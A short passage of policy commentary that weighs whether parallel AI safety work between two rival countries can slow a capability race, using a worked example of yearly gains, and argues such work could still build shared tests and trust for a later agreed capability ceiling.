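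A critic can fairly object that safety in parallel doesn't slow anyone down. In the worked example, both countries keep gaining 10 points a year, and the leader reaches 120 in two years. If researchers need four years to learn how to control a system at that level, better talks between the two governments will not give them the two extra years. Sheehan admits that the approach may be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

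Parallel safety work could still help two governments agree on a ceiling later. Before they can agree to stop at 110, they need tests that both accept, some shared idea of what becomes dangerous above that level, and officials who have dealt with each other before. Parallel safety work can produce all three while each side still suspects the other of wanting to win.
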